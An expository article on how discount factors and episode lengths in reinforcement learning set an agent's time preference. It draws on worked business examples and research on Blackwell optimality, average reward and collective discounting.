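# Discount factors, episode lengths and short-termism in optimising agents

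## What discount factors and episode lengths say about time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number its designers assign to each outcome. Because an action's reward often comes later, the designers must choose two settings before training starts. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. The episode length is the number of steps over which reward counts. Together they determine how the trained program trades the present against the future. Economists call this trade-off a time preference and treat it as a fact about a person or a firm, whereas engineers often choose it to make training run smoothly.

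### An agent that orders stock

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Alibaba uses to restock the warehouses of its online shop Tmall. By October 2025, the system handled every product that Alibaba itself sells there, covering over a million product-warehouse pairs.

The agent is the program that makes the decisions. The state is the information it has at each decision: the stock on hand, the deliveries on their way, and facts about the product such as recent sales, profit margin and any coming promotion. The action is the size of the next order. Orders typically go out every four or seven days, and the goods arrive five or seven days after that. The reward is a score that combines a penalty for days that end with an empty shelf and a penalty for unsold goods. In one of its tests, Alibaba weighted these penalties so that cutting the share of empty-shelf days by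 one percentage point counted about as much as cutting storage time by two days. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Alibaba's policy is a neural network, which training adjusts to improve the score.

Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the reward at each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The stockroom roughly fits this assumption if the state includes deliveries on their way. If the state leaves them out, the agent may well order the same goods twice.

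### The discounted return

Ordering too little today loses sales next week, so the reward of a single step is the wrong thing to maximise. The usual objective is the discounted return, which Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, define as a sum over all later steps:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Here t is the present step and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows directly from the present action. Each later reward is multiplied by γ one more time, so a reward k steps after the first has weight γᵏ. Because Gₜ depends on chance, such as how many customers turn up, the agent maximises the expected value of Gₜ, which is the average over everything that might happen. Only the next reward counts if γ = 0, and all rewards have the same weight, however late they arrive, if γ = 1.

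The discount factor γ is easier to interpret when converted into a number of steps, either an effective horizon or a half-life. The effective horizon is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which equals 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, so one unit of reward at every step forever is worth as much as 100 units now. Rewards beyond step 100 still count, with about 37% of the total weight. The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight, ln(½)/ln(γ), or about 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

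*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a stricter measure, which is the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together can add no more than a chosen small amount. With γ = 0.99 and that amount set to 1% of the largest possible total, the formula gives 459 steps.

### From steps to years

All of these figures are in steps, and a step can last a tenth of a second or a quarter of a year. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) notes that in the standard discrete-time set-up "there is no notion of physical time". Readers therefore need to know the length of a step before they can interpret a discount factor as a time preference.

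The time span implied by a discount factor can change greatly with a small change in γ or a different step length. During one training run of OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it translated into half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes. An average game lasted 40 minutes, so even with the longer half-life, a victory that far away kept only 1/256 of its weight. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a still higher setting, 1 − 1/6300 or about 0.99984, which OpenAI's engineers chose to favour winning over quick gains. Sixteen steps took 2.1 seconds of play, so the effective horizon of 6,300 steps was about 14 minutes, and a victory 40 minutes away kept about 6% of its weight. In an agent that decides once a day, γ = 0.9997 would give a half-life of more than six years.

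The conversion into a yearly rate is the arithmetic of compound interest. A delay of one step multiplies value by γ, which is the same as charging interest of (1−γ)/γ per step, as Dewanto and Gallagher note. With n steps in a year, the interest compounds to

annual equivalent rate = γ⁻ⁿ − 1.

In the other direction, an organisation that wants a yearly rate r needs γ = (1 + r)^(−1/n). The table applies both formulas.

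| Length of a step | Yearly rate implied by γ = 0.99 | Half-life at γ = 0.99 | γ needed for 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.0% | 69 years | 0.909 |
| Month | 13% | 5.7 years | 0.9921 |
| Week | 69% | 1.3 years | 0.9982 |
| Day | about 3,800% | 69 days | 0.99974 |

The values in the last column are easy to get wrong because 0.99 and 0.9982 look nearly alike in a settings file. It helps to compare their distances from 1, which are 0.01 and 0.0018. The agent with the 0.99 setting is more than five times as impatient.

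The length of a step is an engineering choice, and there are technical reasons to change it. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) train a controller on a simulated rocket engine. They describe how often it should act as a trade-off between influencing fast local processes and influencing slower changes in the engine as a whole. But an engineer who shortens the step and leaves γ alone makes the agent more impatient, and may not notice. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the discount rate per unit of time and calculating γ from it. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a work on training robots, derives the rule γ = e^(−λh), where h is the length of a step and λ is the rate. The derivation requires that the discount for a further delay not depend on how much time has already passed. Exponential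 discounting is the only continuous kind that meets this requirement, and it gives time consistency, meaning that a plan made today is still the preferred plan when its later steps fall due. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) rescales γ with the step for a practical reason, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

Discounting is more complicated when the time between decisions varies, as it does for a lift controller that acts when passengers call. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes two ways to discount in that case. One applies γ at every tick of a fine clock, and the other applies it once per decision, however long the gap. Under the second method, the controller discounts a reward an hour away more heavily when traffic is busy, because the hour contains more decisions. The same would be true of a business agent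 that discounts once per decision and acts whenever an email or order comes in.

### The episode as a cut-off

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines an episode as a single run of the agent in its environment, from start to finish. A game of chess is an episode, and so is each 90-day sales history on which Alibaba trained its ordering agent.

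Episode length also sets a time preference, but more crudely than a discount factor does. Without further discounting, reward has full weight up to the last step and none afterwards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) covers both cases in one framework by treating a finite horizon as a discount function that drops to zero after a given step. The equivalent interest rate is 0% until the cut-off and infinite across it. In a 90-day episode, for example, a sale on day 89 counts as much as a sale on day 1, while a sale on day 91 has no weight.

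A cut-off also makes the best action depend on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond the halfway line makes sense only in the final seconds. That is good play because the game then ends. A shop stays open after day 90, even though its training run stops there because the data or the computing budget runs out. Xie and colleagues note that the length of the run can be arbitrary. Alibaba aims to retrain its policy every month and a half, and each version keeps placing orders until the next one replaces it.

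Where the end is artificial, designers can add a terminal value, an estimate of what the situation left behind is still worth. For an episode of N steps the objective becomes

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹R_N + γᴺV(s_N),

where s_N is the state after the last step and V(s_N) its estimated worth. (The lift controller uses the same sum to join one decision to the next.) If V were exactly right, the cut-off would do no harm at all, since V would contain everything that comes later. In practice V is an estimate, and it covers only what its makers thought to put in. Suppose that it counts the stock on the shelves and leaves out the goodwill of customers who found the shelves full. Then, as the end of the episode comes near, the agent has less and less reason to protect that goodwill.

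### Why engineers discount

Some reasons for discounting are mathematical. If a shop runs for ever, any reasonably good policy earns an infinite total, so totals can't be used to rank those policies. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the discounted sum is finite.

Other reasons for discounting concern learning. Many algorithms estimate the value of each state and update the estimate in rounds, replacing it with the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. In the basic version, each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its former size, so the estimates settle on a single answer. At γ = 1 that guarantee disappears, and just below 1 it is weak. The upper bound on the error takes 69 rounds to halve at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.9997. Distant rewards are also noisy, and a lower γ can make learning steadier and faster by giving them less weight.

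The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability of surviving each step. If the agent faces a 1−γ chance of permanent shutdown at every step, whatever it does, then the undiscounted reward it can expect to collect before shutdown equals the discounted return. Anyone who defends a value of γ on this ground can therefore check it against the real hazard. With daily steps, for example, γ = 0.99 describes a business with a 97% chance of closing within the year. Dewanto and Gallagher add that this reading may be inaccurate where the ending depends on the agent's own actions. That caveat applies to the business example, because most companies that fail contribute to their own failure.

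Finally, the people the agent works for may prefer earlier reward. Money received now can earn interest, and inflation reduces what money received later can buy.

Discounting for uncertain survival or a real preference for earlier reward reflects what somebody wants or has reason to expect, whereas discounting to keep sums finite or learning stable does not. Dewanto and Gallagher similarly distinguish discount factors that are part of the problem from those that are an artificial part of the method for solving it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds the same split between economists, who read the factor as a claim about preferences, and reinforcement-learning researchers, who often treat it as a tuning parameter. Moghimi and colleagues complain that the factor is usually chosen with little thought about its effect on the resulting policy.

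*XQCfD* (2026), a paper on faster training methods, follows an earlier rule of thumb and computes the discount factor γ from the episode length. It sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. The rule was not meant for running a company, but in an agent with daily steps, its highest value, γ = 0.995, would amount to a discount rate of about 520% a year.

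A low γ in training is not necessarily a mistake. In their experiments with artificial data, Xie and colleagues used a search program to choose γ from the range 0.98 to 1, or 0.96 to 1, along with settings such as the learning rate. The simulated agent ordered every two days, so if each order counts as one step, a γ of 0.98 implies a discount rate of about 3,900% a year. But the researchers judged the resulting policies by the undiscounted sum of losses over the whole run. Their γ was only a training discount factor, used to find a policy that scored well on that separate measure. A training discount factor becomes dangerous when nobody evaluates the resulting policy over a long enough period.

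Theory does not determine how far ahead an agent should look, so someone has to choose. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out a mathematical model of an ideal agent, calls the choice of horizon the model's only significant arbitrary element. It adds that discounting only introduces a new arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ).

### Intent, cost of capital and short-termism

A natural source for a company's discount rate is its cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on the money they put into the business. Alibaba estimated that its new ordering policy cut stock by 350 million yuan and so saved about 13.3 million yuan a year in cost of capital, which is a rate of 3.8% a year. An agent with daily steps would need a γ of roughly 0.9999 to match that rate.

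An organisation's intent is the trade-off between present and future results that the people who direct it want its agents to make, though they may disagree among themselves. The cost of capital is a starting point for this trade-off, but they may want more or less patience than it implies. Short-termism means giving up later value for a present gain that is worth less at the organisation's own discount rate.

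By this definition, taking money early is often sound. A company whose own discount rate is 10% a year should, for example, accept an action that brings in 100 today and loses 105 a year from now, because that loss is worth about 95 today. If the action loses 120 instead, the loss is worth about 109 today, and going ahead is short-termism. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the 120 loss at about 71 if its steps are weekly and about 3 if they are daily, so it goes ahead in both cases.

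The agent in this example correctly maximised the sum its designers wrote down, but perhaps none of them had worked out the interest rate that sum implied. The question is when a discount factor or an episode length makes an agent act against the organisation's intent in this way, and how much the organisation loses.

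## How a discount factor or a cut-off changes the best decision

Suppose an agent runs a small business and makes decisions once a week. It can buy a machine for 100 that adds 1 to profit every week forever, starting next week. The agent's reward is the week's profit, so buying the machine changes its reward by −100 this week and by +1 in every later week.

### The discount factor as a price limit

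With a discount factor of γ per week, the machine's income is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ).

Buying the machine is worthwhile if this sum exceeds 100, which happens when γ is above 100/101, or about 0.9901. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the income at 99, so it doesn't buy the machine. The machine returns 1% a week, which compounds to about 68% a year, but the agent requires about 69%.

An organisation with a discount rate of 10% a year values the same income at about 545, so by the organisation's reckoning the agent has turned down a gain of about 445. The table gives the highest price that agents with different discount factors would pay.

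| γ per week | Equivalent yearly rate | Highest price for 1 a week for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 1,340% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 69% | 99 |
| 0.99817 | 10% | 545 |
| 0.999 | 5.3% | 999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5% | 9,999 |

A discount factor that is too high also leads to bad decisions. At γ = 0.999, the agent would pay 900 for a machine that is worth 545 to the organisation.

The fault is hard to spot from ordinary behaviour because agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99817 disagree only about purchases that return between 10% and 69% a year. Both would buy the machine if it cost 50 and refuse it if it cost 1,000, so testing an agent only on obvious bargains and obvious wastes of money would not reveal the fault.

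### A cut-off instead of a discount

If the agent instead has a fixed episode of 52 weeks and no discounting, it never buys a machine, because even one bought at the start earns at most 52 before the episode ends.

With 200 weeks, a machine bought at the start earns 200 and leaves a profit of 100. Each week of delay takes 1 off that profit. Once 100 or fewer weeks remain, the machine can at best recover its cost, and the agent stops investing. An owner who watched this agent would see it buy machines readily for almost two years and then refuse identical ones at the same price. (How training software handles such time limits is a matter for the experiments on episode length.)

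No episode length reproduces a 10% discount rate. An agent with a 545-week episode values this machine correctly on the first day, but it ignores a payment of 1,000 in week 600, which is worth about 333 to the organisation today. It would also spend 100 now to receive 110 in week 500, although the organisation values that payment at only 44 today.

### Restoring the decision with a terminal value

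When a 52-week episode ends, the machine's later income is still to come, and at a discount rate of 10% a year it is again worth 545. Suppose the designers discount at that rate within the episode and credit the agent with 545 at the end if it owns a machine. The 52 weekly payments are worth 49.6 today, and the credit, a year away, is worth 495.5. The total is 545.1, which equals the value of the endless stream, so the agent buys the machine. A one-week episode would give the same total.

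The credit has to depend on what the agent did. If the designers add 545 whether or not there is a machine, both choices gain equally and the agent still refuses.

A rough estimate of the terminal value can be enough. At the start of the episode, any estimate above about 55 makes the purchase worthwhile, so the designers could underestimate the value by a factor of nearly ten. But in the last week the estimate must exceed 99, because the machine has only one payment left before the cut-off. Undervaluing an asset may therefore do no harm for most of an episode and then prevent investment near the end.

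A terminal value can also make up for a low γ. With γ = 0.99, a 52-week episode and a terminal value of 545, the agent values the purchase at more than 360, so it buys.

### Patience without limit

An organisation that does not want to name a discount rate could instead ask for an agent so far-sighted that a still higher γ would not change its decisions. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) study this idea in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at some discount factor below 1 and at every higher one. The Blackwell discount factor is the lowest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In the machine example, buying is Blackwell-optimal and the Blackwell discount factor is 100/101.

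Such a threshold exists in every problem with finitely many states and actions. For a fixed policy, the value of each state equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. These equations are linear in the values, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, which in the example is (101γ − 100)/(1 − γ).

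The difference in value between two policies that assign one fixed action to each state is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. A finite problem has only finitely many such policies, so there is a discount factor below 1 above which their ranking no longer changes.

Below the threshold, decisions need not become steadily more patient as γ rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example that includes a choice between a reward of 1 now and a project that pays 6 after one step and costs 8 after two. The project is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ lies between ¼ and ½. An agent therefore takes the immediate reward at γ = 0.2, prefers the project at 0.4 and takes the immediate reward again at 0.6, because a moderately patient agent counts the income but largely ignores the later cost. They also show that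 such examples can have any number of these switches, at any chosen values of γ. An agent that makes the same decision at two discount factors may therefore decide differently at values in between.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove an upper limit on the Blackwell discount factor. It assumes that all probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m, and that all rewards are whole numbers no larger than r∞ in size, divided by m. With S states, the threshold is below 1 − η, where

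η = 1 / (2N^(N/2+2)(L+1)^N), N = 2S − 1, L = 2S·r∞·m^(2S)·4^S.

The machine example has two states (with and without the machine), r∞ = 100 and m = 1, so the formula puts the threshold below about 1 − 4×10⁻¹⁴. A discount factor of that size gives an effective horizon of about 470 billion years, whereas the true threshold gives one of 101 weeks.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) improved the limits in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, but described them as "still very close to 1". Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) give the sharpest current result in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. For the machine, their formula guarantees the Blackwell-optimal decision at any interest rate below 1/1,200 a week, or about 4.4% a year. The true threshold is 1/100 a week,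 so this bound is quite usable.

Larger problems can require a discount factor much closer to 1, and better mathematics can't always remove that requirement. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem whose true threshold is extremely close to 1. In a version with ten states, each attempt gives a reward of −1 and succeeds only after nine advances in a row, each with a 1% chance. Success gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. Attempting is optimal only if the interest rate per step is below about 10⁻¹⁸.

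These results are of little help in choosing γ for a working agent. The formulas require the number of states and the exact probabilities, which a company seldom knows. Training also becomes harder as γ rises: Gaubert and colleagues cite guarantees for some learning methods in which the amount of data needed grows roughly with the cube of the effective horizon. By that measure, moving from γ = 0.99 to 0.99817 multiplies the requirement by about 160. (When data are scarce, a low γ can even give better results, as later experiments show.)

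Blackwell optimality may not be what the organisation wants. In the ten-state problem, a Blackwell-optimal agent keeps paying through an expected 10¹⁸ failures, and it would still buy the machine if the price were a million.

### Tasks that really end

In a task with a natural end, the designers may want the largest total reward and use discounting only to make training stable. But the discounted sum can be a poor guide to the total. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) collected runs of agents in test environments and calculated the total reward and the discounted sum for each run, with γ = 0.97. Runs with the same discounted sum often had very different totals.

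Yin and colleagues also bound the total reward that an agent can lose through training on the discounted sum. Part of the bound shrinks as the agent's value estimates become more accurate. The rest is proportional to 1 − γ times the length of the longest possible episode, and better training does not reduce it. If the agent can loop forever, the longest episode is infinite and so is the bound. They conclude that raising γ can fail to fix the mismatch. Although an infinite bound means that the theorem no longer rules out a loss, it doesn't prove that there is one.

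The following example is meant to show that such losses occur. An agent at A can stay there or move to B, and either choice costs 1. At B it can finish the task for a further cost of 1, or return to A and collect a reward of γ. Without discounting, finishing from A costs 2, while each circuit from A to B and back has a net cost of 1 − γ, so the total cost of circling for ever has no limit. With discounting, circling for ever costs exactly 1 and finishing costs 1 + γ. An agent that minimises discounted cost therefore circles for ever, however close γ is to 1.

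The reward for returning to A is defined as γ, so each time the designers raise γ they also reduce the loss from circling and change the problem. If the reward stays fixed at 0.99, the agent finishes the task as soon as γ exceeds about 0.9967. The example is therefore consistent with Grand-Clément and Petrik's proof that every finite problem has a threshold below 1. But it shows that no single γ is high enough for every problem, because a slower loss needs a higher γ. As a counterpart to the machine example, suppose that closing a product line costs 100 now and keeping it open loses 1 a week from next week. An agent with γ = 0.99 keeps it open for ever.

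Yin and colleagues propose changing the terminal value instead of γ. In their example, crediting the agent with 2/γ for finishing makes it finish. For problems with fixed, predictable transitions and the same positive reward r at every step, they prove that discounting ranks policies in the same order as total reward if the terminal value is below r/(1 − γ), and in the reverse order if it is above. One of their constant-reward examples is CartPole, a standard test in which the agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. If each step earns 1 and γ = 0.99, a terminal value above 100 makes it best for the agent to end the episode as soon as possible by dropping the pole.

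A simpler case is a task with a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026). If every episode lasts exactly H steps, discounting multiplies every policy's chance of success by the same γᴴ, so the ranking of policies does not change.

The agent's ranking of its options can change if success ends the episode early, because earlier successes are discounted less. With γ = 0.99 and a deadline of 200 weeks, certain success in the last week is worth 0.13. A 20% chance of success in week 10 is worth 0.18, so the agent chooses the 20% chance.

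Adalat and colleagues show how high γ must be to limit this bias. To keep the discounted value within ξ of the true probability of success, it is enough that

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H).

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 over 200 weeks requires γ ≥ 0.99974. Then, if one policy's chance of success is more than five percentage points higher than another's, its discounted value is also higher. Because the sum is finite even without discounting, the designers can set γ = 1 and avoid the bias altogether.

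The formula does not apply when rewards arrive throughout the episode. Discounting can then change how policies rank even when every episode has the same length, because one policy may receive its rewards earlier than another.

### The case for average reward

Many business tasks have no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that designers should stop discounting in these tasks and maximise average reward, the long-run reward per step. One of their examples is managing a warehouse's stock.

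Their argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy under discounting as one with the highest value in every state. Such a policy always exists in a small problem, where a table can hold a separate action for each state. A realistic problem has far too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network, which can represent only some of the possible policies. The optimal policy is usually not among them. One of the available policies may do better when stock is low and another when stock is high, and the definition gives no way to decide which is better overall.

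To choose between the policies, the designers need a single score for each, which requires deciding how much each state matters. They could use each policy's discounted value from the starting state. Naik and colleagues object that this favours the beginning of an endless task, even though the agent may never return to its starting state.

Another way to score a policy is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policy scores highest. If the present state is drawn with those weights, the expected reward at every later step is the policy's average reward, r̄. The discounted sum is r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + …, or r̄/(1 − γ), which is highest for the policy with the highest average reward.

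Standard algorithms, however, choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than maximising this score, so γ still affects what they do. Naik and colleagues give the example of a choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. With a low γ, the agent takes the 1 every time.

One objection to simply raising γ is that designers can't know in advance how high it must be, since that depends on how long actions take to have consequences. Many algorithms also become unstable as γ approaches 1. Maximising average reward instead avoids both problems. It also gives every policy a single score, so there is always a best policy among those the network can represent.

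The argument shows that an agent that discounts must choose how much weight to give each state if it cannot represent every policy. It is less convincing as a reason for an organisation to stop discounting. A company deciding whether to buy a machine has good reason to give special weight to its current state, including how much cash it has. A year later it will be in a different state and may rank the available policies differently. That is awkward, but giving up all preference for earlier money would be a large sacrifice to make to avoid it.

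### What average reward leaves out

A single payment of 100 averages out to zero over an endless future. Buying the machine therefore gives an average reward of 1 a week and not buying it gives 0, so an average-reward agent approves the purchase. It would also approve it at a price of ten million, which the machine would take more than 190,000 years to earn back. One-off gains also average out to zero, so the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing a single gift of a million.

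The timing of the purchase doesn't affect average reward either, since buying in ten years' time gives the same long-run average as buying today. Stricter criteria solve this part of the problem. Let ρ be the weekly interest rate, (1 − γ)/γ. Buying now is worth 1/ρ − 100, and for small ρ, buying a week later is worth about 1/ρ − 101. Average reward depends only on the numerator of the 1/ρ term, which is 1 in both cases. Bias optimality, one of the criteria that Gaubert and colleagues study, breaks ties in average reward by comparing the constants, −100 and −101, so it selects buying at once.

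Bias optimality still uses the price only to break ties, so it also allows a price of ten million. Blackwell optimality compares further terms in the same order of priority and gives the same result. The price counts against the income only if ρ is a fixed positive number, so somebody has to choose a discount rate.

Average reward works better when costs recur. If the machine wears out after 200 weeks and the agent has to replace it, the average profit is 0.5 a week at a price of 100 and negative at any price above 200. Restocking a warehouse is much more like this than like a single purchase. The agent is still more patient than most companies, since it would pay 100 for a machine that lasts 101 weeks, even though the income from each machine is worth only 92 when discounted at 10% a year.

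Later research has answered some of Naik and colleagues' objections to discounting and found further limits to the alternatives. Grand-Clément and Petrik showed that designers who know the problem exactly can calculate a safe value for the critical discount factor, and Allamigeon and colleagues have since brought that value closer to the true one. Neither result helps an agent that has to learn the probabilities from experience.

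If the probabilities are uncertain, there may be no optimal policy under the far-sighted criteria. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, study planners who know only a range of possible probabilities and prepare for the worst case within it. The worst case may keep changing as γ approaches 1, so that there is no last switch and no Blackwell-optimal policy. If the uncertainties about different actions in the same state are linked, there may also be no policy with the best average reward. Grand-Clément and colleagues find that both kinds of policy exist for nearly all the ranges used in practice, provided that the uncertainty about each action is separate.

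Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) support average reward in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. They repeat the case against discounting in endless tasks, but grant that a high γ can work well when the best action is clearly better than the others. In their experiments, an average-reward method reliably found optimal policies in a single uninterrupted run, including on problems where earlier methods failed. But the goals in these tests were ones that no finite stretch of early behaviour can spoil, such as eventually reaching a certain state. Average reward suits such goals because early losses don't affect them, so the results are little evidence about problems where early costs matter, such as those of a business that has to pay for its machines.

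In its basic version, the method's guarantee also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues relax this condition to allow some states that the agent cannot return to, provided it is bound to leave them whatever it does. The machine example fails even the relaxed condition, because the business can stay without a machine for as long as it likes but cannot undo the purchase unless it can sell the machine.

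## Whether one discount rate can express what an organisation wants

Average reward gives no weight to what a machine costs, so someone has to choose a discount rate, which is harder when the people in charge disagree. A sales department may want results this year while a research department is willing to wait ten years, but an agent that works for both normally has a single discount factor, γ.

### What a constant rate assumes

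Economists took the constant discount rate from a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson's main aim was to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from income. He wanted to infer this from how the person spreads spending over time, so he had to make satisfaction at different dates comparable. He assumed that the satisfaction U(x) from an income x at time t is worth U(x)e^(−πt) at the start, with the same rate π throughout. For an agent with steps of length 1, e^(−π) is the discount factor γ.

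A constant discount rate implies that the trade-off between payments on two dates depends only on the gap between the dates. In Fievet's example, someone indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 euros in a year is also indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 euros in six. Samuelson warned that his equations described a person who decides once, at the beginning, how to spend over the whole period.

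In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the formula from conditions on preferences. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) restates his result with two conditions. Stationarity means that adding the same year to the start of two plans does not change which one a person prefers. Independence means that years in which two plans are identical do not affect how the person ranks the plans. If a person's preferences are continuous and meet both conditions, a single discount factor and an unchanging measure of satisfaction describe those preferences completely.

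These conditions concern what a person prefers on one particular day and imply nothing about how the same person will rank the same plans a year later. Strotz (1955) took up that question in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined someone who makes the best plan for consuming a fixed stock and is free to reconsider it later. The weight of each future date depends on its distance from the present, so the weights change as time passes. The old plan generally remains the best one only if the ratio between the weights of any two dates stays the same as both come nearer, which requires a constant discount rate. In Strotz's illustration, the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

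Only weights that depend on how far away a date is cause this trouble. Strotz might value champagne more highly on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason applies equally in June and in September. Similarly, a company can give extra weight to the Christmas season, or plan for a rise in interest rates in a particular year, without later having a reason to revise its plans.

A rolling look-ahead can make an agent reverse its plans. Suppose an agent counts all reward in the next 12 months equally and ignores everything later. Offered a reward of 10 in month 12 or a reward of 11 in month 13, it plans to take the 10. A month later, both rewards fall inside its 12-month window, so it switches to the 11.

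### Two divisions and one budget

Suppose a company's sales division discounts profit by a factor of 0.9 a year and its research division by 0.99, which correspond to yearly rates of 11% and 1%. If the directors average the two divisions' valuations, a profit of 1 in t years is worth (0.9ᵗ + 0.99ᵗ)/2.

| Years ahead | Research's share of the joint weight | Joint factor for one further year | Equivalent yearly rate |
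|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.945 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.956 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.965 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 87% | 0.978 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.989 | 1.1% |

The joint discount rate falls with delay because the sales division values distant profit so little that it hardly affects the average. As the delay grows, the joint rate approaches the research division's lower rate.

If the company can have 10 now or 10.4 a year later, it takes the 10, because the later sum is worth 10.4 × 0.945, or about 9.83. If the same choice lies 20 years off, the 10 is worth 4.70 today and the 10.4 is worth 4.78, so the company plans to wait. It keeps that plan until the choice is eight years away, then switches to taking the 10. Neither division would ever switch, since sales would always take the 10 and research would always wait.

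No single γ reproduces these valuations. An agent with γ = 0.945 takes the 10 in both cases, and one with γ = 0.978 waits in both. The differences can become large over long delays. A payment of 100 in 50 years is worth about 31 to the company today, but less than 6 to an agent with γ = 0.945.

Jackson and Yariv consider a large group whose discount factors δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of δᵗ, the weight on a reward t steps away, is 1/(1 + t). This is a case of hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Psychologists have often found that this curve fits human choices better than a constant rate does, and researchers have since looked for it in language models.

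How an agent handles a reversal it could foresee depends on its design. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent that can join a gym now for a reward of −1, exercise one step later for −16, and receive a benefit of 30 one step after that. With weights of 1, ½ and ⅓, the sequence is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

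A resolute agent, in Skalse and Abate's terms, keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent pays for the membership and then goes home, which it initially ranked as the worst outcome. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home, so it never joins. An organisation that revises its plans every year without expecting to do so resembles the naive agent, and it can keep paying for preparations it later abandons.

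### Whether a better rule for combining opinions would help

The directors might try a rule other than averaging, such as protecting whichever division is worse off. Jackson and Yariv prove that no such rule solves the problem. They assume that each member of a group discounts at a constant rate, that these rates differ, and that all members evaluate the same stream of consumption or budgets. The group's ranking must come from a smooth function, respect unanimity (if everyone prefers one stream, so does the group) and satisfy the stationarity and independence conditions. The only rules that meet all these requirements follow the preferences of a single member, or of several members who agree exactly.

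Jackson and Yariv also show that voting doesn't help. Majority votes over a rich enough set of budget plans produce cycles, in which plan A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

They then asked laboratory subjects to choose payment streams for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, meaning that they were more impatient about immediate payments than about the same payments further off, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the subjects chose only once between fixed streams and were not asked later whether they had changed their minds. The experiment is therefore evidence against stationarity, but it does not show whether the subjects would have abandoned a plan.

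Millner and Heal use the same distinction to criticise the theorem. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines stationarity with an unstated assumption that the group will rank future streams next year as it does today. A group that drops that assumption can give every member some weight and still keep to its plans, but it must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year.

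In the two-division company, the starting weights of 50% each become 13% for sales and 87% for research after 20 years. The joint factor for the following year is then 0.13 × 0.9 + 0.87 × 0.99, or 0.978, the figure the directors used when they planned to wait, so the company waits. The reversal occurred only because the directors went back to equal weights when the time came to choose.

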